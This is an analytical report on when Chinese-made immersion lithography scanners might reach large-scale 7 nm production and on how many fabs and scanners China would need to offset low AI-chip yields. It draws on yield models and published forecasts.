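Qualifying a scanner in a fab is slow. A wafer can spend two or three months in the fab, so engineers may wait that long to learn whether a change to the scanner improved the finished chips. They also have to work out whether the scanner or another machine caused a defect. SMIC allowed more than a year between its first tests in 2025 and its target for production use.

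Chinese chipmakers used to avoid testing domestic machines. A semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that none had "ever dared to activate such a machine" in its fabs. But in 2025, Nikkei found that SMIC and CXMT were continuing to test Chinese equipment even though they had lost a significant number of chips by using it. An engineer at the toolmaker Naura said chipmakers also give domestic suppliers the settings and data from their foreign machines.

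### A forecast based on ASML's history

In June 2026, the publication The Substrate and AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, released the most detailed estimate of when Chinese immersion scanners capable of making 7 nm chips will enter large-scale commercial use. A working prototype or a small batch of chips would not count.

The forecast uses ASML's history to make a simple starting estimate. It takes the date when China reached an early stage and adds the time the outside world took to get from a similar stage to 7 nm production. One method compares whole industries, using SMEE to represent China's. The other compares individual machines and treats Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as roughly equal to an ASML machine from 2007.

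| Comparison | Time taken elsewhere | Chinese starting date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, early | 30 years, from the first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| Industry, late | 27 years, from ASML's first 248 nm scanner (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm production | SMEE's first 248 nm scanner, 2011 | 2038 |
| Machine, early | 8 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to the NXT:1980Di (2015) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
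| Machine, late | 11 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm production | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |

The midpoint of the full range is 2035. The range shows how much the estimate depends on which starting and finishing dates are used, so it does not give a probability that China will finish before 2032 or after 2038.

All four calculations also depend on one company's experience. The industry comparison is weaker still because chipmakers did not need a 7 nm scanner for most of those 30 years. They were developing earlier generations of chips, and ASML improved its machines alongside them. China knows from the start what machine it wants, so it may be able to go faster. But SMEE started almost from nothing, while ASML came out of an existing research project at Philips.

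AI Futures Project gives several reasons why China might beat the base rate:

- Its engineers know which of ASML's approaches worked, and can take apart the ASML scanners that China already owns.
- They can hire people from ASML and its suppliers, steal trade secrets, and use foreign components while Chinese ones are still in development.
- A national investment fund with about $48 billion to spend has made lithography a target, so suppliers can develop parts without a commercial case for them.
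- AI systems can already write some of the software, and could later improve simulations and run experiments.

The AI Futures Project considers AI's effect one of the largest uncertainties. Better software could reduce the number of experiments, but engineers would still have to grind lenses and run wafers.

Most reasons to expect a later date concern the Chinese toolmaker's suppliers and customers. ASML developed its machines with the leading chipmakers TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and bought parts from suppliers that were already the world's best. Many Chinese suppliers, by contrast, grew out of university research. Export controls on other equipment could also limit how many advanced wafers a Chinese fab can spare for testing a scanner, and low yields would make the test results harder to interpret.

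Fabs that can buy ASML's machines also have little commercial reason to join these tests, though China's rule on buying domestic equipment may push some to do so.

### Whether the July news disproves the forecast

ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the July announcement as embarrassing for AI Futures Project's forecast, which was then about a month old. The headline is slightly wrong, since 2035 was the middle of a range that began in 2032. Its larger mistake is comparing the first few machines with a forecast about commercial scale. AI Futures Project already knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027, and expected the machine to resemble the NXT:1950i.

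Under the forecast's own method, the July news brings the estimate forward by one year if the machines of 2026 really are equal to the NXT:1950i, which ASML began shipping in 2009. ASML took six more years to produce the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC started 7 nm production three years after that. Adding six and nine years to 2026 gives 2032 to 2035, compared with 2033 to 2036 in the original machine comparison.

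Even that assumes the new scanners work as well as a 17-year-old ASML design did. If they are closer to the slow prototypes that Raaijmakers describes, the original dates need no change. Large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese scanners by 2029 or 2030 would be strong evidence against the forecast. Before then, the best sign would be repeat orders from SMIC, because a fab that buys more scanners after testing one presumably finds them useful.

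### Other estimates

| Source | Date of estimate | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's chief executive | 2024 | China is 10 to 15 years behind |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | March 2026 | Fully domestic DUV machines by 2030 |
| Chinese chip executives | March 2026 | Trial operation of an all-Chinese 7 nm line by 2030, as a goal |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | 7 nm-capable immersion scanners in large-scale use between 2032 and 2038 |
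| UBS | September 2026 | High-volume production of immersion scanners between 2028 and 2031 |
| @lithos_graphein | November 2026 | Later than 2030 |

UBS expects Chinese DUV scanners to reach high-volume production in two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). That looks several years more optimistic than AI Futures Project's forecast, but both could be right, because published accounts of the UBS note do not mention 7 nm chips. China could build many scanners for 28 nm fabs by 2030 and still need several more years to make them accurate enough for 7 nm.

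UBS also wrote that China was at a similar stage to ASML in 2004. The comparison was apparently about EUV, judging by the title of Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*, though readers could mistake it for a judgement on immersion scanners because ASML shipped its first one that year. UBS had looked at patents for light sources and lasers and found China about where ASML stood 15 years before it mass-produced EUV machines.

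The lithography engineer @lithos_graphein flatly rejects the idea that China will make scanners as good as the export-controlled ones by 2030. The engineer's main evidence is Nikon, which makes excellent immersion scanners but struggles to sell them. Nikon sold 11 in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next, according to Tom's Hardware. These sales are good evidence that technical quality alone does not win customers from ASML, but they are less useful for predicting what would happen under an import ban, because Nikon's customers could always buy from ASML instead.

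The engineer also argues that China has misjudged the problem by treating lithography like the etching and deposition machines it has learned to make. Some of China's own chip executives seem to share part of this concern. In March 2026 the heads of Naura, the memory maker YMTC and the design-software company Empyrean called for a coordinated national effort to build working lithography systems by 2030, according to Reuters' *China's Chip Bosses Urge Policy to Create 'China's ASML'* (2026). SMIC's co-founder Wang Yangyuan joined them. Tom's Hardware reported that they described the country's toolmaking industry as "small, fragmented, and weak" and complained that the state was spreading its money across too many competing projects.

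According to TrendForce, the executives said that China had made breakthroughs in lasers, wafer stages and optics for EUV but had not yet combined them in one system. Their goals for 2030 were a secure domestic supply chain for 28 nm chips, stable production at 14 nm, and a 7 nm line in trial operation. Even under this ambitious plan, large-scale 7 nm production would not begin until the 2030s.

Tom's Hardware calls Aishengna the first apparent product of this pressure to consolidate. That is uncertain because Aishengna was already two and a half years old when the executives published their appeal, and nobody has reported when it absorbed the other teams. Still, putting SMEE's and Yuliangsheng's engineers in one company is what the executives were asking for. It also leaves China with fewer independent attempts to fall back on if Aishengna's design has a serious flaw.

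China's EUV machine is much further from production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the prototype in Shenzhen could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. AI Futures Project estimates that China will reach large-scale 5 nm production with its own EUV machines between 2037 and 2044, and UBS does not expect China to develop a viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines within a decade. When a ban on immersion scanners first took effect, the EUV project would matter mainly because it competes for engineers with China's work on immersion scanners.

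### What new machines would add to the fleet

How many imports Chinese-made scanners could replace depends on their speed as well as their number. The table starts from the 343 immersion scanners in Shilov's report. The first case assumes that Chinese machines are as fast as imported ones. The second assumes that they expose 100 wafers an hour, which Raaijmakers gives as the commercial minimum, compared with 275 for an imported machine. Both cases assume equal uptime.

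| Chinese scanners built in a year | Added capacity if they match imports | Imported scanners they equal at 100 wafers an hour | Added capacity at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5% | 2 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 6% | 7 | 2% |
| 100 | 29% | 36 | 11% |

A hundred good scanners a year would fully replace China's recent imports. If each scanner processed 100 wafers an hour, China would need almost 250 a year, nearly twice as many as ASML ships worldwide.

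Output could grow quickly once the design works. If Aishengna built 20 scanners in 2027 and doubled production every year, it would make 160 in 2030, bringing its total to about 305. At their slower speed, those 305 machines would do the work of about 111 imported ones. This schedule is very fast for such a complicated product, and lens and laser suppliers would have to expand just as quickly.

Chinese scanners could increase the supply of AI chips before they can make 7 nm chips. A mature fab could use them for 28 nm production and transfer some of its NXT:1980i machines to an advanced fab. Twenty Chinese scanners, each processing 100 wafers an hour, would free about seven ASML machines. Both fabs would lose some production during the move, and the advanced fab would have to match the transferred machines to its existing scanners. But the Chinese scanners would only need to qualify for 28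 nm production, which could happen years before the dates in the AI Futures Project forecast.

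## How many fabs make up for a low yield

When few of the dies on a wafer work, a chipmaker can make up for the low yield by moving more scanners to its advanced line and processing more wafers. This takes little extra capacity for small dies, but the large dies in AI chips can require several times as many fabs, or even dozens of times as many. To make 20 million dies of 800 mm² a year, China would need about a quarter of its immersion scanners or fewer at a 20% yield, and most or all of them at 5%. Designs that tolerate defects greatly reduce the number of fabs and scanners needed.

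### Why large dies fail more often

A particle, a bubble in the immersion water or a misplaced cut can ruin a die. Defect density, D, is the average number of such fatal defects per square centimetre. The simplest yield model, the Poisson model, assumes that a single defect ruins a die and that defects occur randomly and independently.

A die with area A then has A × D defects on average. Suppose it consists of n tiny squares, each too small to hold more than one defect. The chance of a defect in any one square is AD/n, and the die works only if every square is clean, which has a probability of (1 − AD/n)ⁿ. As the squares get smaller and n grows, this probability approaches the Poisson yield:

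**Y = exp(−A × D)**

At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a 1 cm² phone chip has a yield of exp(−0.5), or about 61%. An 8 cm² AI die has a yield of exp(−4), or about 2%. The AI die is like eight phone chips side by side that all have to work, so its yield is the phone chip's yield raised to the eighth power.

D includes only defects that break a circuit, and a defect of a given size is less likely to break the wider wires of older nodes. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips made of several dies, accounts for this with a "critical area" ratio that is lower for older nodes.

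### What clustering changes

Real defects tend to cluster. Suppose a wafer has 100 dies and 400 fatal defects. If the defects land at random, only about two dies have none. If they all land in one quarter of the wafer, 75 dies have none, even though the average defect density is the same.

In 1964 the engineer Murphy found that the Poisson model was much too pessimistic for large chips, according to Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan, in *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*. Murphy let the defect density vary from place to place, with values near the average most likely and none above twice the average. Later researchers replaced Murphy's triangular distribution with a more flexible one, the gamma distribution, which leads to the negative binomial model:

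**Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)**

The cluster parameter, α, is low when defects cluster strongly. Bogdanov and colleagues give a typical range of about 0.3 to 7. As α becomes very large, the formula approaches the Poisson model. When α = 1, it becomes the Seeds model, another early one. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), another cost model, uses the same formula and calls the Seeds and negative binomial models the most widely used.

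This table uses 0.5 defects per square centimetre throughout.

| Model | Formula | 1 cm² phone chip | 8 cm² AI die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | exp(−AD) | 61% | 2% |
| Murphy | ((1 − exp(−AD)) / AD)² | 62% | 6% |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | (1 + AD/2)⁻² | 64% | 11% |
| Seeds | 1 / (1 + AD) | 67% | 20% |

The models give nearly the same yield for the phone chip, but their yields for the AI die differ tenfold. Bogdanov and colleagues write that clustering effectively disappears once α exceeds 4 or 5. That is a reasonable rule for small chips, but with α = 5 the AI die still yields 5%, nearly three times the Poisson yield.

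This makes it risky to estimate AI chip yields from phone chips. If an analyst knows only that a 1 cm² chip yields 61%, the Poisson model predicts about 2% for the 8 cm² die, while the negative binomial model with α = 2 predicts 9%. The first estimate implies five times as many fabs as the second.

Some losses also occur outside the die. *Chiplet Actuary* multiplies die yield by the yields of the wafer, packaging and final testing. If each of those three is 95%, a die yield of 20% gives an overall yield of about 17%.

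### From yield to fabs

The number of fabs a chipmaker needs is:

**Fabs = N / (12 × W × G × Y)**

N is the target number of working dies per year, W is the number of wafers each fab starts per month, G is the number of whole dies per wafer, and Y is the yield.

In this illustrative example, the target is 20 million working dies a year, each 800 mm², and each fab starts 10,000 wafers a month. A 300 mm wafer has the area of 88 such dies, but only about 65 whole ones fit because the dies are square and the wafer is round. Each fab therefore prints 12 × 10,000 × 65 = 7.8 million dies a year, including defective ones.

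| Yield | Working dies per wafer | Wafer starts a month | Fabs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39 | 43,000 | About 4 |
| 20% | 13 | 128,000 | About 13 |
| 5% | 3 | 513,000 | About 51 |
| 2% | 1 | 1.3 million | About 128 |

One of Nikkei's sources said China aims to add 500,000 wafers of advanced capacity by 2030, according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. If that is a monthly figure, as capacity figures usually are, it would fall just short of even the 5% case. According to the article, export controls on equipment make it unclear whether China can expand that much.

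Money may be less of an obstacle. If a processed wafer costs an illustrative $10,000, each working die costs about $260 at a 60% yield, $770 at 20% and $3,100 at 5%. A company selling finished accelerators for $20,000 each could afford even the $3,100 die. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that China's advanced logic fabs would not be viable without subsidies, but that the subsidies were tiny compared with what the country had spent on electric cars, steel and solar panels.

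### The capacity multiple

A low-yield producer must process more wafers than a high-yield producer to make the same number of working dies. The ratio of the two wafer counts is the capacity multiple. For the same die, it equals the higher yield divided by the lower one. A producer with a 20% yield needs three times as many wafers as a rival with a 60% yield, and one with a 5% yield needs 12 times as many.

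In the Poisson model, the multiple depends on die area and on the gap between the two defect densities:

**Multiple = exp(A × (D_low-yield − D_high-yield))**

A fab with more defects needs more wafers than its competitor to make the same number of working chips, and doubling the area of the die squares that multiple. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023), repeated a rumour that SMIC's 7 nm process had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, twice as many as comparable TSMC processes. If so, SMIC would need only 7% more wafers than TSMC to make the same number of working 1 cm² phone chips, but 75% more for 8 cm² AI dies. A fab can therefore be competitive in phone chips but far behind in AI chips.

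Counting wafers understates the extra lithography needed. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that each wafer also takes 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours as at TSMC. If so, a fab that needs 3 times as many wafers per working die needs 4.5 to 6 times as many scanner hours, and one that needs 12 times as many wafers needs 18 to 24 times as many hours.

The ratio could be higher for the layers that EUV suits best. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices*, written before 7 nm production began, cites ASML's count of 34 lithography steps with immersion and multi-patterning, compared with 9 with EUV. ASML was trying to sell EUV machines at the time. Finer processes also need more exposures. In 2023, Chinese research groups were considering as many as six masks for a single layer at 5 nm, according to SemiWiki.

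Extra exposures can also lower the yield. Suppose every exposure and the etching that follows add 0.005 fatal defects per square centimetre. A process with 40 exposures then has a defect density of 0.2, and an 8 cm² die yields 20%. With 60 exposures, the density rises to 0.3 and the yield falls to 9%. Each wafer takes 1.5 times as much scanner time and gives less than half as many working dies, so a scanner's output of working dies falls by about 70%.

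### The same sum in scanners

The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the roughly 90 immersion scanners China bought in 2024 could support "several million" 7 nm wafer starts. It puts each machine's theoretical maximum at 2.4 million passes a year (one pass exposes one wafer once), so 90 machines could make at most 216 million passes a year.

That ceiling is a scanner's rated speed multiplied by the number of hours in a year. ASML (2015) put the NXT:1980Di's speed at 275 wafers an hour, and 275 × 8,760 is about 2.4 million. The calculation leaves no time for maintenance, faults, reprinted layers or waiting for the next batch of wafers.

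According to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i*, the most productive scanner of that model has processed 4,600 wafers in a day. At that rate, it would make 1.7 million passes in a year, 30% below the institute's ceiling. The latest models process over 6,000 wafers a day, according to ASML's *DUV lithography systems*, but most of China's scanners are older. ASML (2010) reported that more than 25 immersion scanners had each processed over one million wafers in a year, an achievement it recognised with membership of a "million wafer club". Scanners have become faster since then, so one million is a cautious figure for a modern machine.

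Converting passes into wafers also requires knowing how many immersion exposures each wafer needs. Many of the 80 or more lithography steps in a 7 nm chip can use dry scanners. Patel and colleagues counted over 60 lithography layers in SMIC's 7 nm process, of which about 40 were critical. The table shows how many wafers, in millions, 90 scanners could process in a year.

| Passes per scanner a year | 40 exposures | 60 exposures | 80 exposures |
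|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 million, the institute's ceiling | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.7 million, the NXT:2000i's best day all year | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 million, the 2010 club | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

A realistic range is about 1.5 to 2.5 million wafers, assuming 60 exposures and leaving out the ceiling. That is less than "several million", but at 65 dies per wafer and a 20% yield, it still comes to about 20 to 33 million working dies of 800 mm².

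Patel and colleagues made a similar calculation in 2023 for SMIC's first 7 nm fab, which they had heard would have 15 immersion scanners. They halved ASML's claimed 330 exposures an hour to 165, because they expected SMIC to use twice the dose of light, and assumed that all 60 layers needed the best scanners. They got about 30,000 wafers a month, which also assumes that the scanners never stop. But if only the 40 critical layers used these scanners, the fab could reach the same output with them running two-thirds of the time, so the estimate is reasonable.

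The next table again uses the target of 20 million dies a year and assumes 60 immersion exposures per wafer. The lower number of scanners in each range assumes 1.7 million passes a year per scanner, and the higher number assumes 1 million.

| Yield | Passes needed | Scanners needed | Share of China's 343 scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31 million | 18 to 31 | 5 to 9% |
| 20% | 92 million | 55 to 92 | 16 to 27% |
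| 5% | 369 million | 220 to 369 | 64 to 108% |
| 2% | 923 million | 550 to 923 | 160 to 269% |

China could therefore offset a 20% yield with about a year's worth of scanner imports, if it used all of them for AI chips. It could offset a 5% yield only by taking most of its scanners away from memory and mature chips, and it could not offset a 2% yield at all.

Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million dies is much smaller. Even at a 5% yield, meeting it would take only 18 to 30 scanners if each die is 800 mm². The institute is therefore probably right that China's fleet can print that many dies, although its calculation ignores downtime.

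A fab can also run its scanners more slowly to improve its yield. A scanner's output of working dies is proportional to its speed times the yield, so running it 20% slower produces more working dies if the yield rises by more than a quarter, for example from 20% to 26%.

### Faults that every line shares

The fab formula works well for random defects because they ruin different dies on different wafers, so each extra wafer adds some working chips. Other faults come from the design or the manufacturing recipe, and every production line that uses the same design and recipe has them.

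One way to include these faults is to multiply the Poisson yield by S, the share of dies that would work if there were no random defects:

**Y = S × exp(−A × D)**

If a badly placed via ruins half the dies, S is 0.5, and the chipmaker needs twice as many fabs until its engineers correct the design. Extra fabs can't make up for a logic error that makes every die useless, because S is then zero.

Multi-patterning creates more opportunities for shared faults. If the recipe for quadruple patterning deposits a film slightly too thick, every fab that copies it will print uneven lines. Designers also have to follow more complicated layout rules. David Abercrombie of Mentor Graphics told Semiconductor Engineering that it becomes harder to see how a layout causes an error. Greg Yeric, a fellow at the chip designer Arm, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-patterning problems grow* that severe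 multi-patterning could cause three or four misalignments.

A die can also fail because it is too slow or uses too much power, even if none of its parts are broken. Engineers call the share of dies that pass tests for speed and power the parametric yield. Patel and colleagues considered this the more important unknown about SMIC's process. The defect density they had heard about is little help in estimating it, and extra fabs running the same recipe would probably produce a similar share of slow chips.

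Running many fabs in parallel also makes a shared fault more expensive. If each wafer takes two or three months to process, 13 fabs that each start 10,000 wafers a month have 260,000 to 390,000 wafers in progress at any time. If engineers find a fatal design error only when they test finished chips, most of those wafers may be lost. A cautious company would try a new design in one fab before copying it to the others, which would delay the other fabs' output.

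### Learning at several sites

Yield usually improves as engineers trace defects and correct their causes. If production is spread over several sites, each site processes fewer wafers, so its engineers have less data to learn from unless the sites share their results.

Suppose defect density falls by 20% each time a site doubles the total number of wafers it has processed, and five sites working separately have each reached 0.3 defects per square centimetre. An 8 cm² die would then have a 9% yield. If one team had learned from all those wafers, it would have reached about 0.18 defects per square centimetre, which gives a 24% yield. The five sites would therefore get more than 2.5 times as many working dies from the same wafers if they shared everything they learned.

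Chinese fabs seem to share some of their know-how. SMIC developed its advanced processes in Shanghai, and its co-chief executive Liang Mong-Song has been the top technical adviser on repeating the approach at other plants, including in Beijing, according to KrASIA. Huawei and SMIC will work together on yields and future processes, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). But every site has its own machines and local faults, and a small group of experts can work on only so many at once.

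Having several lines can also help because their defect densities differ. Suppose one line has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and another has 0.5. On an 8 cm² AI die, the better line yields 45% and the worse one 2%. On a 1 cm² phone chip, the yields are 90% and 61%. A company making both products should therefore put its AI dies on the better line and its phone chips on the worse one. This means a new fab with too many defects to make AI chips can still increase their supply by taking over phone chip production from a better fab.

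### Chip designs that tolerate defects

Designers can reduce the capacity multiple without lowering the process's defect rate, for example by replacing a large die with several smaller ones in the same package. The 800 mm² processor in *CATCH*'s test case is just small enough for a scanner to print as a single die, but a chipmaker could also split it.

This table compares a producer with 0.5 defects per square centimetre and a rival with 0.07, the level that Patel and colleagues' rumour implied for TSMC. It uses the Poisson model and ignores the cost of joining the dies.

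| Design | Yield of each die at D = 0.5 | Complete sets per wafer at D = 0.5 | Capacity multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 800 mm² die | 2% | 1 | 31 |
| Two 400 mm² dies | 14% | 10 | 5.6 |
| Four 200 mm² dies | 37% | 28 | 2.4 |

Splitting the chip into four dies reduces the multiple from 31 to its fourth root, about 2.4. The total silicon area is the same, but a defect now ruins 200 mm² instead of 800. But the chipmaker has to test the dies before packaging them, because the chance that four untested dies all work is 0.37⁴, or about 2%, the same as for the large die.

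The smaller dies need extra circuits to communicate, and some packages fail during assembly. If each die grew by 10% and one package in ten failed, the producer would still get about 21 working packages per wafer, down from 28. The connections also cost money and use power. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) therefore includes the cost of both the silicon and the data wires between modules.

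Spare circuits can also make up for low yield. AI processors contain many copies of the same computing core, so a designer can include more cores than the finished product needs and switch off the faulty ones. For this reason, *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling* uses the negative binomial model to estimate yield core by core.

Suppose an 800 mm² die has 24 cores of 25 mm² each, plus 200 mm² of shared circuits that must all work. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre:

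1. The shared circuits work on 37% of dies.
2. Each core works 88% of the time.
3. The chance that all 24 cores work is only 5%, so the yield without spares is about 2%.
4. The chance that at least 20 cores work is 86%, so a product that needs only 20 has a yield of 0.37 × 0.86, or about 32%.

Giving up a sixth of the cores therefore raises the yield about 17-fold. If the cleaner rival makes the same 20-core product, the low-yield manufacturer needs 2.8 times the rival's capacity to match its output, down from 31 times.

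A company can also sell chips that miss the main specification at a lower price. If it also accepted dies with 16 to 19 working cores, the yield in this example would rise to almost 37%. Accepting dies with even fewer working cores would not raise the yield further, because a defect in the shared circuits still makes a die unusable. Buyers would need more of these cheaper chips to get the same amount of computing.

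Binning means sorting finished chips by performance and quality. A chipmaker with many slow chips can loosen its binning limits to sell more of them. According to Patel and colleagues, Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, which Samsung made with poor yields, varied in performance by 10% or more from one phone to another. Huawei's phones varied less, which they took as a sign that SMIC had not needed to loosen its limits.

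All this makes published yields hard to compare. In the 24-core example, the same wafers have a yield of 2%, 32% or 37%, depending on what the company counts as a working chip.

### Whether extra capacity is a good answer

In 2023, Patel and colleagues made one of the clearest early arguments for offsetting low yields with more fabs. They wrote that 30,000 wafers a month could supply over 10 million dies a year the size of Nvidia's H100, even at a 50% yield. The arithmetic is correct, but the rumoured defect density they cited, 0.14 per cm², gives a yield of only about 33% for an 800 mm² die under the Poisson model, or 7.6 million dies a year. SMIC could make up the difference by including spare cores to replace defective ones.

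In 2025 Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC needed at most 20,000 wafers a month to make "millions of Ascend die per month". They must have meant per year, since 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.3 million dies of 800 mm², including defective ones. At a 20% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would give about 3 million working dies a year. Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC could make more by giving Huawei's AI chips a larger share of its wafers or by improving its yield. SMIC had been giving AI chips a small share because phone processors made better business sense.

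TrendForce reports that CNAS argues China could make enough chips this way to narrow its computing gap with the United States, despite the low yields and high costs. The chips would use more electricity, but CNAS considers this a smaller problem for China because the country is adding energy capacity about ten times as fast as the United States.

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see how companies made them, did not expect SMIC's newest process, N+3, to be viable for data-centre AI chips (*Can China even build data center AI chips?*, 2026). It found that SMIC could make a production-quality phone processor on N+3, but data-centre AI chips have much larger dies, which would have low yields. The firm thought China might continue anyway out of national pride, even without commercial success.

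Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considered a strategy in which foundries such as SMIC double their wafer capacity and designers combine smaller dies in one package. It concluded that smaller dies with advanced packaging would allow reasonable yields and large volumes. This is consistent with the earlier analysis, which covered large dies. Doubling capacity alone would offset a capacity multiple of only 2, far too little for an 800 mm² die on a poor process but almost enough for the four-die design.

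More logic fabs are useful only if China can also get the other parts of an AI chip. If high-bandwidth memory remains scarce, China may have to store the extra processor dies.

The AI Futures Project points out that China cannot expand 7 nm production without more immersion scanners, whether imported or good enough domestic ones. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month needs about four to seven scanners, so a year's imports of 90 could equip 12 to 21 such fabs. A sales ban would prevent China from building most of these fabs unless it moved scanners from others. But a company with 100 scanners making AI dies could gain as much output by raising its yield from 20% to 25% as by adding 25 scanners. A sales ban would not prevent that improvement in yield, though losing ASML's servicing could make it harder.

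## What Chinese chip output shows about adding capacity

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits its output more than a shortage of wafers does. This suggests that extra wafers can make up for low yields, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because many earlier Ascend chips contained dies from TSMC, and because nobody outside SMIC and Huawei seems to know what share of SMIC's AI dies work.

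### What SMIC can print

SMIC has shipped three versions of its 7 nm technology: N+1 in 2022, N+2 in 2023 and N+3 in late 2025. It uses N+3 to make the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes a teardown of that chip and reports that N+3 is well behind TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report fuller measurements from SemiAnalysis' own laboratory. They put N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 108 million of TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process that uses some EUV. To reach this density, SMIC had to divide its pitches further than TSMC did. N+3's finest wires repeat every 32.5 nm, which takes quadruple patterning, while N6's repeat about every 40 nm and need only double patterning. N+3's transistor fins are about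 32 nm apart, which is also consistent with quadruple patterning from one exposure at a 128 nm pitch.

Power efficiency has not kept up with density. Apple's low-power phone core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core designs, and part from the newer TSMC processes Apple uses.

TechInsights doubted N+3's suitability for data-centre AI chips because of the limits of DUV, the newness of the process and the size of the dies. Its analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy had already predicted "significant yield challenges", mainly because of the tight wire pitch, Tom's Hardware reported. These are engineers' expectations. A teardown cannot measure yield, because the chip in a shop-bought phone has already passed its tests and failed dies never leave the factory. TechInsights has since reconstructed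 N+3's complete mask set in its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, but a mask set shows only how many exposures a wafer needs, not the yield.

Huawei seems to have used N+3 for AI chips anyway, but with smaller dies. Epoch AI reports that SMIC makes the processor dies for the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, on N+3. Each package holds two dies of about 400 mm², compared with two of about 665 mm² in the previous model, the 910C.

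The smaller die should help a lot. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of die size by assuming that a 137 mm² Kirin yields 70%. In the Poisson model, the same defect density gives a yield of about 18% for the old 665 mm² die and 35% for the new 400 mm² one. A wafer would then hold about 14 working dies of the old size or 50 of the new, so the new size would give roughly twice the area of working silicon.

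### What the yield figures rest on

Most published yields for SMIC's AI chips come from press reports with unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* covers an early Korean report about the 910B, a chip with one processor die. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* relays a Financial Times story. In the forum post *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, huemens reproduces press coverage of a Morgan Stanley forecast. The hardware news site Wccftech reported a rumour about SMIC's 5 nm-class process.

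| Source | Date of figure | Product | Yield | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean report, via Tom's Hardware | 2024 | Ascend 910B | 20% | Unnamed source, ambiguous wording |
| Financial Times, via Tsai and Li | Early 2025 | Ascend 910C | Nearly 40% | Industry sources |
| American Enterprise Institute | March 2025 | SMIC 5 nm-class | As low as 20% | News item about an unfinished process |
| Tipster, via Wccftech | 2025 | SMIC 5 nm-class | 60 to 70% | Rumour that another tipster rejects |
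| Morgan Stanley, via huemens | September 2025 | Ascend 910B | 30% at the end of 2025, 70% by 2027 | Bank's forecast |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800 mm² die | 12% | Calculation from an assumed phone-chip yield |

None of these figures rests on published physical evidence. The Financial Times' sources may have seen production data, so its figure probably deserves the most weight, but it concerns the older N+2 process. The Korean report is harder to use because translators disagree about whether it means that four out of five chips were useless or that four out of five had defects Huawei could work around by switching off cores.

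The American Enterprise Institute cites a March 2025 item on the hardware site TechPowerUp for both its "as low as 20 percent" figure and its estimate of the extra cost. According to the item's headline, SMIC was on track to finalise its 5 nm process that year, so the 20 percent figure cannot describe volume production.

Morgan Stanley's 30% yield for the 910B also has a problem, because according to huemens the bank's chart gives only 5% for the 910C. The 910C is two 910B dies in one package, so huemens correctly objects that both chips should have the same die yield. The bank may have multiplied the yields of the two dies, since the chance that two untested dies both work is 9%, and assembly losses would lower it further. But a chipmaker would test the dies before packaging them, so the 5% should not be used to calculate how many wafers are needed.

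### Wafer capacity and new fabs

Estimates of advanced wafer capacity vary less than estimates of yield. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) estimates that SMIC has enough ASML scanners for about 35,000 wafers a month at each of two Shanghai fabs, SN1 and SN2.

| Source | What it covers | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC at 7 nm and below, end of 2025 | 45,000 |
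| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | The same, 2026 | 60,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | The same, 2027 | 80,000 |
| American Affairs, 2026 | SN1 and SN2 at full size | 70,000 |
| American Affairs, 2026 | SMIC, Hua Hong and Huawei fabs, end of 2026 | Nearly 100,000 |

At 60 immersion exposures per wafer, 60,000 wafers a month would occupy 25 to 43 scanners, and 100,000 would occupy 42 to 72. Even 72 scanners is only about a fifth of China's 343 immersion scanners, so the fleet could support far more advanced production than these estimates show.

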